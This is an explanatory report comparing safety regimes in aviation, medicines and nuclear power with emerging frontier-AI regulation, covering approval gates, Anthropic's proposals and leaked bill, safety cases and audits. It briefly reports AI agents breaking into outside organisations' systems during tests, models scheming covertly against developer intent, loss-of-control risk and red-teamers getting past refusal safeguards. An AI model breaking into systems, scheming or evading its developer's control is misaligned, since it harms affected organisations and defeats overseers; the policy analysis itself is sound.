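# Applying safety regulation from aviation, medicine and nuclear power to artificial intelligence

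## How dangerous technologies are regulated, and what governs AI today

A safety regime is the set of rules, tests, licences, inspections, reports and penalties a government uses to control a dangerous technology. Aviation, medicines and nuclear power have had such regimes for decades, but artificial intelligence (AI) has only the beginnings of one. The difference is clearest in what a company must do before it puts a new product into use. Before a new design of airliner can carry passengers in the United States, its maker must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets the safety rules. This process, called type certification, takes years. The maker loads the wings to one and a half times the greatest force it expects in service, flies prototypes for months, and usually shows that a full cabin can be emptied in 90 seconds with half the exits shut.

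A company that releases a new AI model in California has to publish a report about it on its website. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so both may appear on the same day. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and a few similar facts. The largest developers must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found, and how much outsiders were involved. The company doesn't need anyone's permission to release the model, and no official has to read the report first.

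### The parts of a regime

Regimes vary a good deal between industries, but most of them have the same eight parts:

- A defined product, so that everybody knows what a permission covers. A medicine's licence names the active substance, the dose, the form and the conditions it treats.
- A standard, meaning some statement of how safe is safe enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has set itself a goal for people who live near a reactor: their risk of sudden death from an accident there should be no more than a thousandth of the risk they run from all other accidents.
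- Required tests, which give a firm something it can pass or fail. For medicines these are mainly clinical trials, which compare patients who take the drug with patients who do not.
- A gate, where the product stops until an authority lets it through. An American utility cannot load fuel into a new reactor without the Commission's leave.
- An independent assessor, someone other than the maker who checks the work. In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies audit the makers of riskier medical devices.
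- Monitoring in use. A trial of a few thousand patients will miss a rare side effect, so Britain's medicines regulator collects reports of suspected ones from doctors and patients through its Yellow Card scheme.
- Accident investigation, preferably by people with no stake in the blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board works out the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone.
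- Liability and insurance, which settle who pays. Each American reactor operator buys private cover for its own plant and owes a share of the bill if an accident at any other plant exceeds that plant's cover.

The parts of a regulatory system depend on one another. An official deciding whether to approve a product needs a standard to judge it by, and an assessor without agreed tests can give little more than an opinion. Somebody also has to choose the standard. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, compared the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries and found that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, weighing it against the technology's benefits. Makers then have to show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors check repeatedly.

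Regulators differ in what they count as a good result. Among the British regulators in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), the medicines agency is responsible for whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe, while the aviation authority also looks after passengers' choice and value for money. Some parts of regulation also work poorly in practice. In *New rules?*, Davies and Smakman (2024) studied British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions and found that some sectors had done monitoring in use rather badly, though more resources could help.

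Lawyers often sort these duties by timing. Before-release (*ex ante*) rules, such as requirements for clinical trials and type certification, apply before a product reaches its users. After-release (*ex post*) rules apply from then on, and include duties to report accidents and liability for damage. Before-release rules can prevent injuries if tests can reveal the danger in advance, but they delay safe products as well as unsafe ones. After-release rules let people use a good product immediately and draw on experience of real use. However, they mostly take effect after somebody has been hurt, and they work poorly if nobody can trace the harm to the product or if the firm responsible cannot pay.

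A law can impose duties before a model's release without requiring approval. California requires a report by the day of release, but nobody can reject the model based on it. The term "approval regulation" covers only regimes in which a firm must run tests and a regulator uses the results to allow or forbid the next step, such as sale.

### How aviation, medicines and nuclear power came by their regimes

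American aviation got its first federal safety law in 1926, when the Air Commerce Act put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. The industry had asked for the law because it believed the public would not otherwise trust flying. Crashes led to many of the later reforms. A 1935 crash that killed a US senator, Bronson Cutting, helped bring about a stronger law in 1938. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, and two years later Congress created the agency that is now the FAA. The federal board that investigates accidents dates from 1967.

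Drug laws have followed disasters even more closely. The 1906 US law covered adulteration and false labels, but companies could still sell a new drug without testing whether it was poisonous. In 1937 a Tennessee firm sold a liquid antibacterial drug without such a test. Its solvent was toxic, and more than a hundred people died, many of them children. The next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. Thalidomide, a sedative, later caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world. In response, the United States in 1962 required proof that a drug works and explicit approval before sale. Britain set up a committee in 1963 to which companies voluntarily submitted new drugs, and Parliament passed a licensing law in 1968.

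Nuclear power is a partial exception. Governments controlled it from the start because it came out of the atomic bomb. The United States created a licensing system in 1954, before it had any commercial nuclear power stations, and in 1974 Congress took regulation away from the agency that also promoted nuclear power. But accidents still led to much of the regulation. A fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led to Britain's licensing law of 1959. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded its own inspection body.

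These regimes mostly developed over decades, after disasters. Davies and Smakman, whose cases include medicines but neither aviation nor nuclear power, write that British regimes "emerged over time in response to growing harm". They take this as encouragement that a government can set up an AI regulator now and improve it as evidence comes in. The history can also be read more warily, because legislators learned from the deaths of 1937 what a drug company ought to test for, and a regulator that starts before a disaster lacks that lesson. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should carry out its AI law, call this an evidence dilemma. Rules that come too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

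How much it helps to delay deploying AI depends on whether the harms it would cause in the meantime can be undone. Unmanaged deployment means releasing a product at scale with no body responsible for testing it, monitoring it or correcting its harms. Much of the nineteenth-century trade in patent medicines, some of them full of opium or alcohol, worked this way. A lasting social cost is harm that persists after its cause is known, because people cannot easily undo the technology's use or effects. Thalidomide's makers took it off the German and British markets within weeks of the public warnings in late 1961, but the children it had injured had those injuries for life. If AI can cause lasting harm, holding back unmanaged deployment may prevent some of it, but if developers can repair most of its harms once they notice them, delay may do little except postpone the benefits.

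### What sets an AI model apart

The AI models discussed here are very large files of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, using enormous amounts of text, images and computer code, until the model's outputs become useful. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers tend to use a compute threshold, the amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies to a model. California's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. This total includes the original training run and any later training by the developer, such as fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset). Most of the heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

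Developers don't program a model's abilities line by line, so they find out what it can do largely by testing it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, that provides evidence about its risks. For example, a tester might give the model some software and see whether it can find and exploit a flaw. Such results can influence government policy. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington research centre, this prompted the White House to explore government review of models before release, for the first time under the second Trump administration.

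Developers can also change a model after release by training it further, connecting it to new tools or altering its safeguards, sometimes without users noticing much. Airlines modify aircraft too, but aviation regulators expect to approve major changes to a certified design. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and leaves each large developer to explain, in its own published safety framework, how it decides when a change is big enough. Other companies also build the same model into search engines, tutoring programs and office software. Testing the model alone would miss the many risks that, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, arise from how a particular system works in its setting rather than from the underlying model's abilities.

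Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and retrain it, even to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and sells access, so it can still withdraw the product or cut off a customer. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models widen competition and strengthen cyber defence, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

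Developers can use their newest models inside the company, for instance to write code and do research, long before releasing them to the public. This internal deployment has no close parallel in the sale of medicines, but it can still affect outsiders. In the summer of 2026, 高 reports, both OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Under California's law, a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger the public report. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

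### The rules in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only California's is fully in force, and has been since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened. Illinois's follows during 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Federal testing is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers submit models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) explains. The resulting framework exempts open models, according to Dahlkamp,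 Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At that point, a federal power to block unsafe models existed only in a draft Senate bill, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate those models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports. The Act's rules for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027 and August 2028, according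 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Since August 2023, China has required companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion to register with the authorities and pass a security assessment, which mainly concerns the content a model may produce.

Several of the eight parts are missing from current AI regulation or present only in outline. No American AI law contains a gate, and California leaves each large developer to define the level of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Outside evaluation is optional in California and New York and compulsory in Illinois, according to CSIS. Özcan describes AI risk management as mainly self-governance by private firms, with government oversight based mostly on voluntary commitments. That is now partly out of date, since a large developer in California must obey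 the safety framework it publishes and the Commission has enforcement powers. But in the United States, AI firms still largely decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that government agencies commonly make in the older industries.

The federal arrangement is not always voluntary in practice. In June 2026 an export-control order forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of another model to a few partners whom officials vetted individually. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom 高 quotes, calls the arrangement soft compliance, because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a threat to national security. The United States has thus sometimes restricted access to AI models without a published standard for when it would do so.

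Four positions dominate the debate, even among people who agree on most of these facts. Supporters of approval want a regulator to review a frontier model's test results and approve the model before its public release. Others would borrow audits, incident reporting and safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) from the older industries, but would not let any official veto a release. Sceptics of new safety agencies would rather rely on liability and existing laws, so that developers pay for the harm they cause and useful products don't have to wait for a licence. Others think the most advanced AI could be catastrophic even before anyone sells it, and that only controls as strict as those on nuclear technology would be adequate.

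## The case for requiring approval before an AI model is released

People who want approval for AI models usually have in mind the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine can go on sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto based on the results. Governments often have one without the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report certain test results, but it gave no official the power to stop a release because of them. A city that caps the number of taxis can refuse to allow another one, but it does so without testing anyone's driving.

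Testing and the veto strengthen each other. A firm that decides for itself when to launch will test until it expects the launch to pay. A regulator usually wants more evidence than that, because some of the injuries a bad product causes would cost the firm little. To win approval, the firm therefore tests for longer than it otherwise would, and it follows the regulator's methods because other results would not count. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of this kind of regulation comes from the experiments, and little from the official decision.

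The firm also has to think about its next product. Drug companies earn most from their newest medicines, partly because of patents, so even a very profitable company depends on future approvals, and good standing with the regulator can make those more likely and faster. AI developers are in a similar position, since they replace their best models within months and would need approval repeatedly. Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that AI should have an approval regime. They take no view on whether approval is efficient even for medicines, and they doubt that AI yet meets the conditions that make approval workable, such as having a product the regulator can define.

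### How a medicine and an airliner get approval

An American drug company first tests a new molecule in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company files an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first human trial. The FDA has 30 days to object, and if it doesn't, the trial can begin. In phase I, doctors usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. In phase II, they try it on perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients, which is enough to measure the benefit and detect the more common side effects.

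The company then submits a dossier with all its trial results, its manufacturing data and its proposed label. FDA scientists review the data, often redoing the statistics, and inspectors may visit the factory. The agency generally aims to decide within about a year, or sooner for urgent treatments. It can approve the drug or send back a list of deficiencies, which may mean another trial. The FDA's silence no longer counts as consent at this stage, and the company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it.

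After approval, the company must report suspected side effects, and the FDA can order further studies, change the label or take the drug off the market. This part of the system is weaker than the approval stage. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. The study covers only one year's drugs, but it suggests that once a company has approval, its wish to stay on good terms with the FDA motivates it less than the threat of refusal did.

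When a company applies for a type certificate for an aircraft design, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists the safety rules that apply. If the rules don't cover a feature of the design, the agency writes special conditions for it. The company and the agency then agree on how to show compliance with each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or flight. Inspectors check that the test aircraft match the drawings. The company's pilots fly the aircraft first, and FAA pilots fly it once the agency has accepted the company's data. The FAA issues the certificate only when the company has shown compliance with every rule on the list. The factory then needs a production certificate, and each aircraft it builds needs a certificate of airworthiness.

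The FAA can also ground an aircraft it has already approved. Its rules did not cover the use of lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, so it wrote special conditions for them in 2007 and certified the aircraft in 2011. In January 2013 one battery caught fire on the ground in Boston and another failed in flight over Japan, and the FAA grounded the American fleet until Boeing had redesigned the installation. The special conditions had proved inadequate, but nobody died, partly because the agency could find every aircraft and keep it on the ground.

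### China's gate for public AI services

China already has a narrow form of approval for AI services offered to the public. Companies must register services such as chatbots and image generators with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and complete a security assessment. The registration is officially a filing, not a licence, but companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. Baidu, the search company, unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but kept it to a limited group of users until the end of August, when the regulator accepted the first group of services.

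The company carries out the security assessment itself or hires somebody to do it, following a February 2024 technical standard that has since become a national standard. The company inspects samples of its training data and writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of these to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Provincial officials examine the file and test the service before the national regulator decides.

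By the end of 2024 the regulator had listed 302 services that had completed the process, and the total passed 600 during 2025. A product built on a model that has already completed it generally needs only a simpler local registration, and models that a company uses internally are exempt. The 31 risks start with political content, such as incitement to overthrow the state, and also include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of the pass marks concerns whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control. China has therefore shown that a government can make AI companies meet numerical standards for hundreds of products before launch. It is harder to infer from this whether requiring approval would work for catastrophic risks, because they are much harder to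 test for than whether a chatbot declines a political question.

### Designs for an AI gate, 2023 to 2025

*Safe before sale*, written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop and published by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023, adapts FDA oversight to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. In Hendrix's podcast interview *An FDA for AI?* (2023), the two said that scrutiny should grow with a model's risk and novelty, and that developers should deal with the regulator from early development onwards and give it wide access to information. Stein compared the clinical trial to a sandbox, a controlled setting in which officials could study a model closely before its release. A central body would oversee the foundation models, and existing regulators would approve particular products built on them, such as medical software. Stein saw no need to match the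 FDA's staff of 18,000.

Most of all, Stein and Dunlop wanted developers to have to show that their models were safe before release. Britain's AI Safety Institute had by then obtained early access to some models, but Dunlop pointed out that its staff had to find the dangers themselves. Requiring approval would also let the regulator learn about the technology by examining successive applications, as FDA staff had done. Stein accepted that the method suits risks that a trial can uncover, and that a regulator working so closely with an industry may lose some independence.

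*Certified Safe* (2024) added an earlier approval step. Under its scheme, which covers only the largest AI projects, a developer would need approval before starting a large training run and again before deploying the finished model. Carpenter and Ezell argue for starting this early because a thief could copy and use an unreleased model, whereas a drug that fails its trials mostly goes unused and harms nobody. The scheme's main difficulties are developers who deploy without permission, the lack of an agreed standard for when a model is ready, unreliable experiments, the need to let obviously safe models skip the process, and the administrative burden.

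In *When Code Isn't Law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) base their case for licensing on a technical problem with AI models. An inspector can check a bridge or an ordinary program against its specification, but nobody can do this with a model whose behaviour emerges from training. They still consider the expert agencies that oversee aviation and nuclear power a good pattern for AI. They would give one authority the power to license developers, require disclosures about training data and models, and intervene quickly. The authority would contain today's opaque models while governments funded research into designs that engineers could mathematically prove safe. Such proof, known as formal verification, goes well beyond what the FDA asks of a drug company, which has to show that a medicine works in patients but need not fully explain how.

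The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) proposes a weaker form of testing before release. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model, including by publishing its weights, without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

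But the bill does not require a model to pass the tests. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, and a developer that had cooperated fully could then release the model however bad the report was. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, this is mandatory testing with a veto only over firms that refuse it. Hawley and Blumenthal intended the programme partly to work out what the permanent rules should be, and the department would have 360 days to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements to Congress. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, the two pressed for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections.

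### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

By then Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had asked for the government to have the power to block models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied his company's proposals in June 2026, Amodei explains why he changed his mind about timing. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers, as he had seen happen with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. He considered disclosure laws the best choice at the time, and expected them to produce evidence for stricter rules later. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded him that stricter rules were now needed. He wants regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA, with compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government able to block or reverse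 a release.

Amodei's enthusiasm for approval has limits. In the same essay, he argues that the FDA and its European counterpart should speed up to cope with medicines that AI helps to discover. A drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the process, and he thinks the agencies' procedures are based too much on the expectation that a new drug will fail.

The detailed proposal, Anthropic (2026), covers a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would test for four risks:

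- help with making biological weapons;
- offensive hacking;
- loss of control, in which a system acts outside its developer's control;
- automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three.

The company would publish the results, issue a wider risk report every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the most capable models would publish a review, including any disagreement about how large the risks are. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, officials could rate the evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies.

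Anthropic sets out several options for giving an agency the power to block a model. The agency might act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time or access, or if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Possible checks on the agency include requiring it to go to court for any of these measures and forbidding it to act on its own judgement of the risk.

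This is not strictly approval regulation, because a developer could release a model unless the agency found fault with it, whereas a drug company cannot sell a medicine until the FDA approves it. The proposal is closer to the rule for starting a drug trial, which a company can do unless the FDA objects, though even then the company must first wait 30 days. Still, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposals with the same title as the essay, described the proposed power to block releases as stronger than existing law or any proposal then before Congress.

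Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft bill among lawmakers that was hard to reconcile with that promise. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. It would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

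Safety advocates objected to nearly every part of the mechanism. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, set out their complaints:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no official standard to meet. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.
- The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or to the evaluators.
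- The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.
- States could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, and the department could not write stricter standards as the technology changed.

The most damaging comparison is with Anthropic's own June framework, which offered court enforcement as one option among several, suggested exploring licences for evaluators, and opposed overriding state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the best measures the company was proposing. The company's October draft bill relied on court enforcement, dropped the licences and overrode state laws anyway. A spokesperson nonetheless told Politico that the bill represented the framework's proposals. Hashim found that the draft improved on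 the rival FRONTIER Act in the House in some ways, including better security rules and provisions on automated AI research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough", and that the company promised to revise it.

Much depends on whether the company or the government has to go to court. Stan reported that the terms senators were discussing in September would let the government block a model, and the company could then sue. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available while the government tried to prove its case. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

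*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares stronger proposals that members of Congress put forward in December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before each release, with independent organisations doing the testing. Hashim thinks this would in effect put into law what the Trump administration already does informally. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, by which time developers would probably have replaced their current models several times. A revised FRONTIER Act also includes a power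 to block models, but no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

### Why stop a model beforehand

The best reason to require approval before release, rather than rely on the simpler threat of fines and lawsuits, is that the threat only works on a firm that could pay. Suppose that releasing a model would bring its developer $1 billion in profit and its users another $1 billion in benefits, but might cause an accident costing $100 billion. If the developer has $10 billion in assets, that is the most it can lose, so it gains on average from releasing the model as long as the chance of an accident is below 10%. For society as a whole, the expected cost exceeds the benefits if the chance is above 2%. A 5% chance would therefore not deter the developer, and doubling the fine would make no difference, because the developer could not pay the original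 fine.

Money also cannot undo some of the harm. Dunlop argued against releasing models first and fixing them afterwards because a mistake that affects the general public is very hard to reverse, and he suggested giving researchers early access instead. His argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, since no regulator could stop the copies from being used, as the FAA did when it grounded the 787. Requiring approval makes the developer produce its evidence before release, while someone can still act on it.

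The argument for requiring approval is weaker for a very rich developer, or for harms small enough that insurance would cover them. It also assumes that tests can reveal the danger before release. If they can't, requiring approval delays every model and stops few of the dangerous ones.

### Whether licensing would protect the biggest developers

Critics of licensing suspect that large AI companies favour it because they can afford the lawyers and testers, while a newcomer cannot. That suspicion is understandable, since Anthropic helped draft these proposals. Dunlop answered that the cost of computing power and data was already pushing the industry towards a few large firms, with single training runs costing perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. If so, compliance adds a little to an existing barrier, though he did not think such concentration was certain. Stein cited a calculation by The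 Future Society, a policy organisation, that complying with the EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models costs under 2%, apparently of what a developer spends on the model. Those rules were lighter than the ones he was proposing, so a full approval regime would cost more.

Approval rules can also exempt small firms. A start-up below Anthropic's thresholds would have no new duties. This would protect most newcomers but do less for those most likely to challenge the leading companies. A well-funded rival spending $1 billion a year on research would fall under the rules before it had earned anything, and waiting a few months for approval could hurt it more than it would hurt a company with older models already on sale. Dunlop pointed to the European Medicines Agency, which has an office to guide smaller companies through its procedures and can reduce their fees. An AI regulator could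 do the same, but lower fees would not shorten the wait.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can keep track of them all. Cheaper training would bring in more competitors, as critics of licensing want, but it would also make it harder for the regulator to know who was building what.

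## The case for borrowing audits, safety cases and incident reporting without a veto

Some people who think AI could cause a catastrophe still oppose letting officials veto a model's release. They want developers to explain in writing why a model is safe, let outsiders check the explanation, and report what goes wrong. A drug regulator can cite a failed trial when rejecting a medicine, because researchers spent decades agreeing on what a trial has to show. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for frontier models, so an official who blocked one would rely mostly on personal judgement, and a mistaken refusal would keep a useful product from everyone. Explaining, checking and reporting can begin with less agreement, and the resulting records could help in writing a standard later. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal law, also objects to relying on "a single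 institutional gatekeeper" when several kinds of expert could examine a model.

In the older industries, though, audits, safety cases and incident reporting mostly developed alongside regulators who could close a plant or ground an aircraft. How well these practices would work for AI without that power depends partly on how much it contributed to their effectiveness.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, a company makes a claim (for example, that a reactor is acceptably safe to run on a particular site), presents evidence such as test results, and argues that the evidence supports the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to Britain's nuclear industry, where it formally began in 1965. Britain extended it to offshore oil and gas in 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

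Conventional rules might specify how thick a wall must be, and an inspector checks that it complies. A safety case instead requires the company to find its own hazards and reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth. This suits a technology that the company understands better than the regulator does. But a British oil platform cannot operate until the regulator accepts its safety case. If the regulator had no such veto over AI, someone else, such as an auditor or an insurer, would need to examine the safety case closely.

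Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model through its website, and claims that this will not significantly raise the risk of a biological attack. Following the layout that Feakins and colleagues use in their own example, it would support the claim with evidence from development, from release and from the period afterwards:

- During development, it removed papers on making viruses more dangerous from the training data. Its evidence is that the model does much worse on virology questions than a version trained on everything.
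- For the release, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a second program to screen them. Specialists spent 500 hours trying to get past both and succeeded twice.
- After release, staff will review suspicious conversations. In drills they closed the offending account within an hour.

In the argument, the developer has to explain why these results support the claim. It might say that the specialists were at least as skilled as a likely attacker, that their two successes yielded nothing useful, and that an hour is too short for anyone to learn much. A critic can dispute any of these steps. If the developer later publishes the weights, the screening and account closures will no longer protect anybody, so the developer will need a new safety case.

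A safety case also records the remaining risk and who accepted it. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reported that a new training method had cut a model's scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. In an established safety regime, a named person would have to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

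Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the British government's AI Security Institute has published templates for parts of one. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI researchers mostly design safety cases for a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers argue from decisions made throughout the design, and a test such as firing dead birds into an engine is only one step among many. They also found a template in which the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested directly on test evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Some of the AI literature suggests that a company's safety culture matters as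 evidence only for less capable models, but Feakins and colleagues argue that it matters more as models become more dangerous.

A safety case could become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms what its writers already believed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years' service must be safe, and they missed the danger that destroyed the plane.

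AI researchers have some answers. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 framework much of the later work follows, chose to focus on deployment decisions and said that developers could adapt the method to training. Developers also have a good reason to rely on tests, because arguing from a design requires knowing why it works, and the developers of neural networks usually don't. Feakins and colleagues accept that it will be hard to prove mathematically that such systems are safe, but developers still choose the data, the architecture and the training method, and could record and defend those choices.

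Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries instead that arguing for a conclusion distorts a developer's thinking, and says the developer should simply collect evidence. The York paper accepts this as a fair criticism of the AI version of safety cases, since engineers who do the job properly collect evidence about hazards from the start. The paper examines documents, not accidents, so it cannot show that the traditional method would make AI models safer. But it does weaken the usual argument for AI safety cases, which appeals to the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, because the AI version leaves out most of the traditional method.

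### Independent audits

The most familiar audits are of company accounts. An outside accountant sees ledgers and contracts that investors cannot, and publishes an opinion they can use. The system needs agreed accounting standards, access to the books, and an auditor independent enough to displease the client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted such other work and set up a board to inspect auditors.

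Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something similar for AI developers. Auditors would verify what a company says about safety and security, and judge its practices against relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, because testing one model reveals little about whether a thief could steal the weights or whether managers overrule their safety staff. They would need access to the model's internals, training records, figures on how the company allocates computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. They would look for four sorts of danger: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

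Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, graded by how much confidence each justifies. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want this level for frontier AI generally, and they want the leading companies to reach the next level soon, with more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's word. At the top level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do an audit at either of the two highest levels. Brundage and colleagues also want a finding to lapse automatically when the facts behind it change, which for an AI product could be within days.

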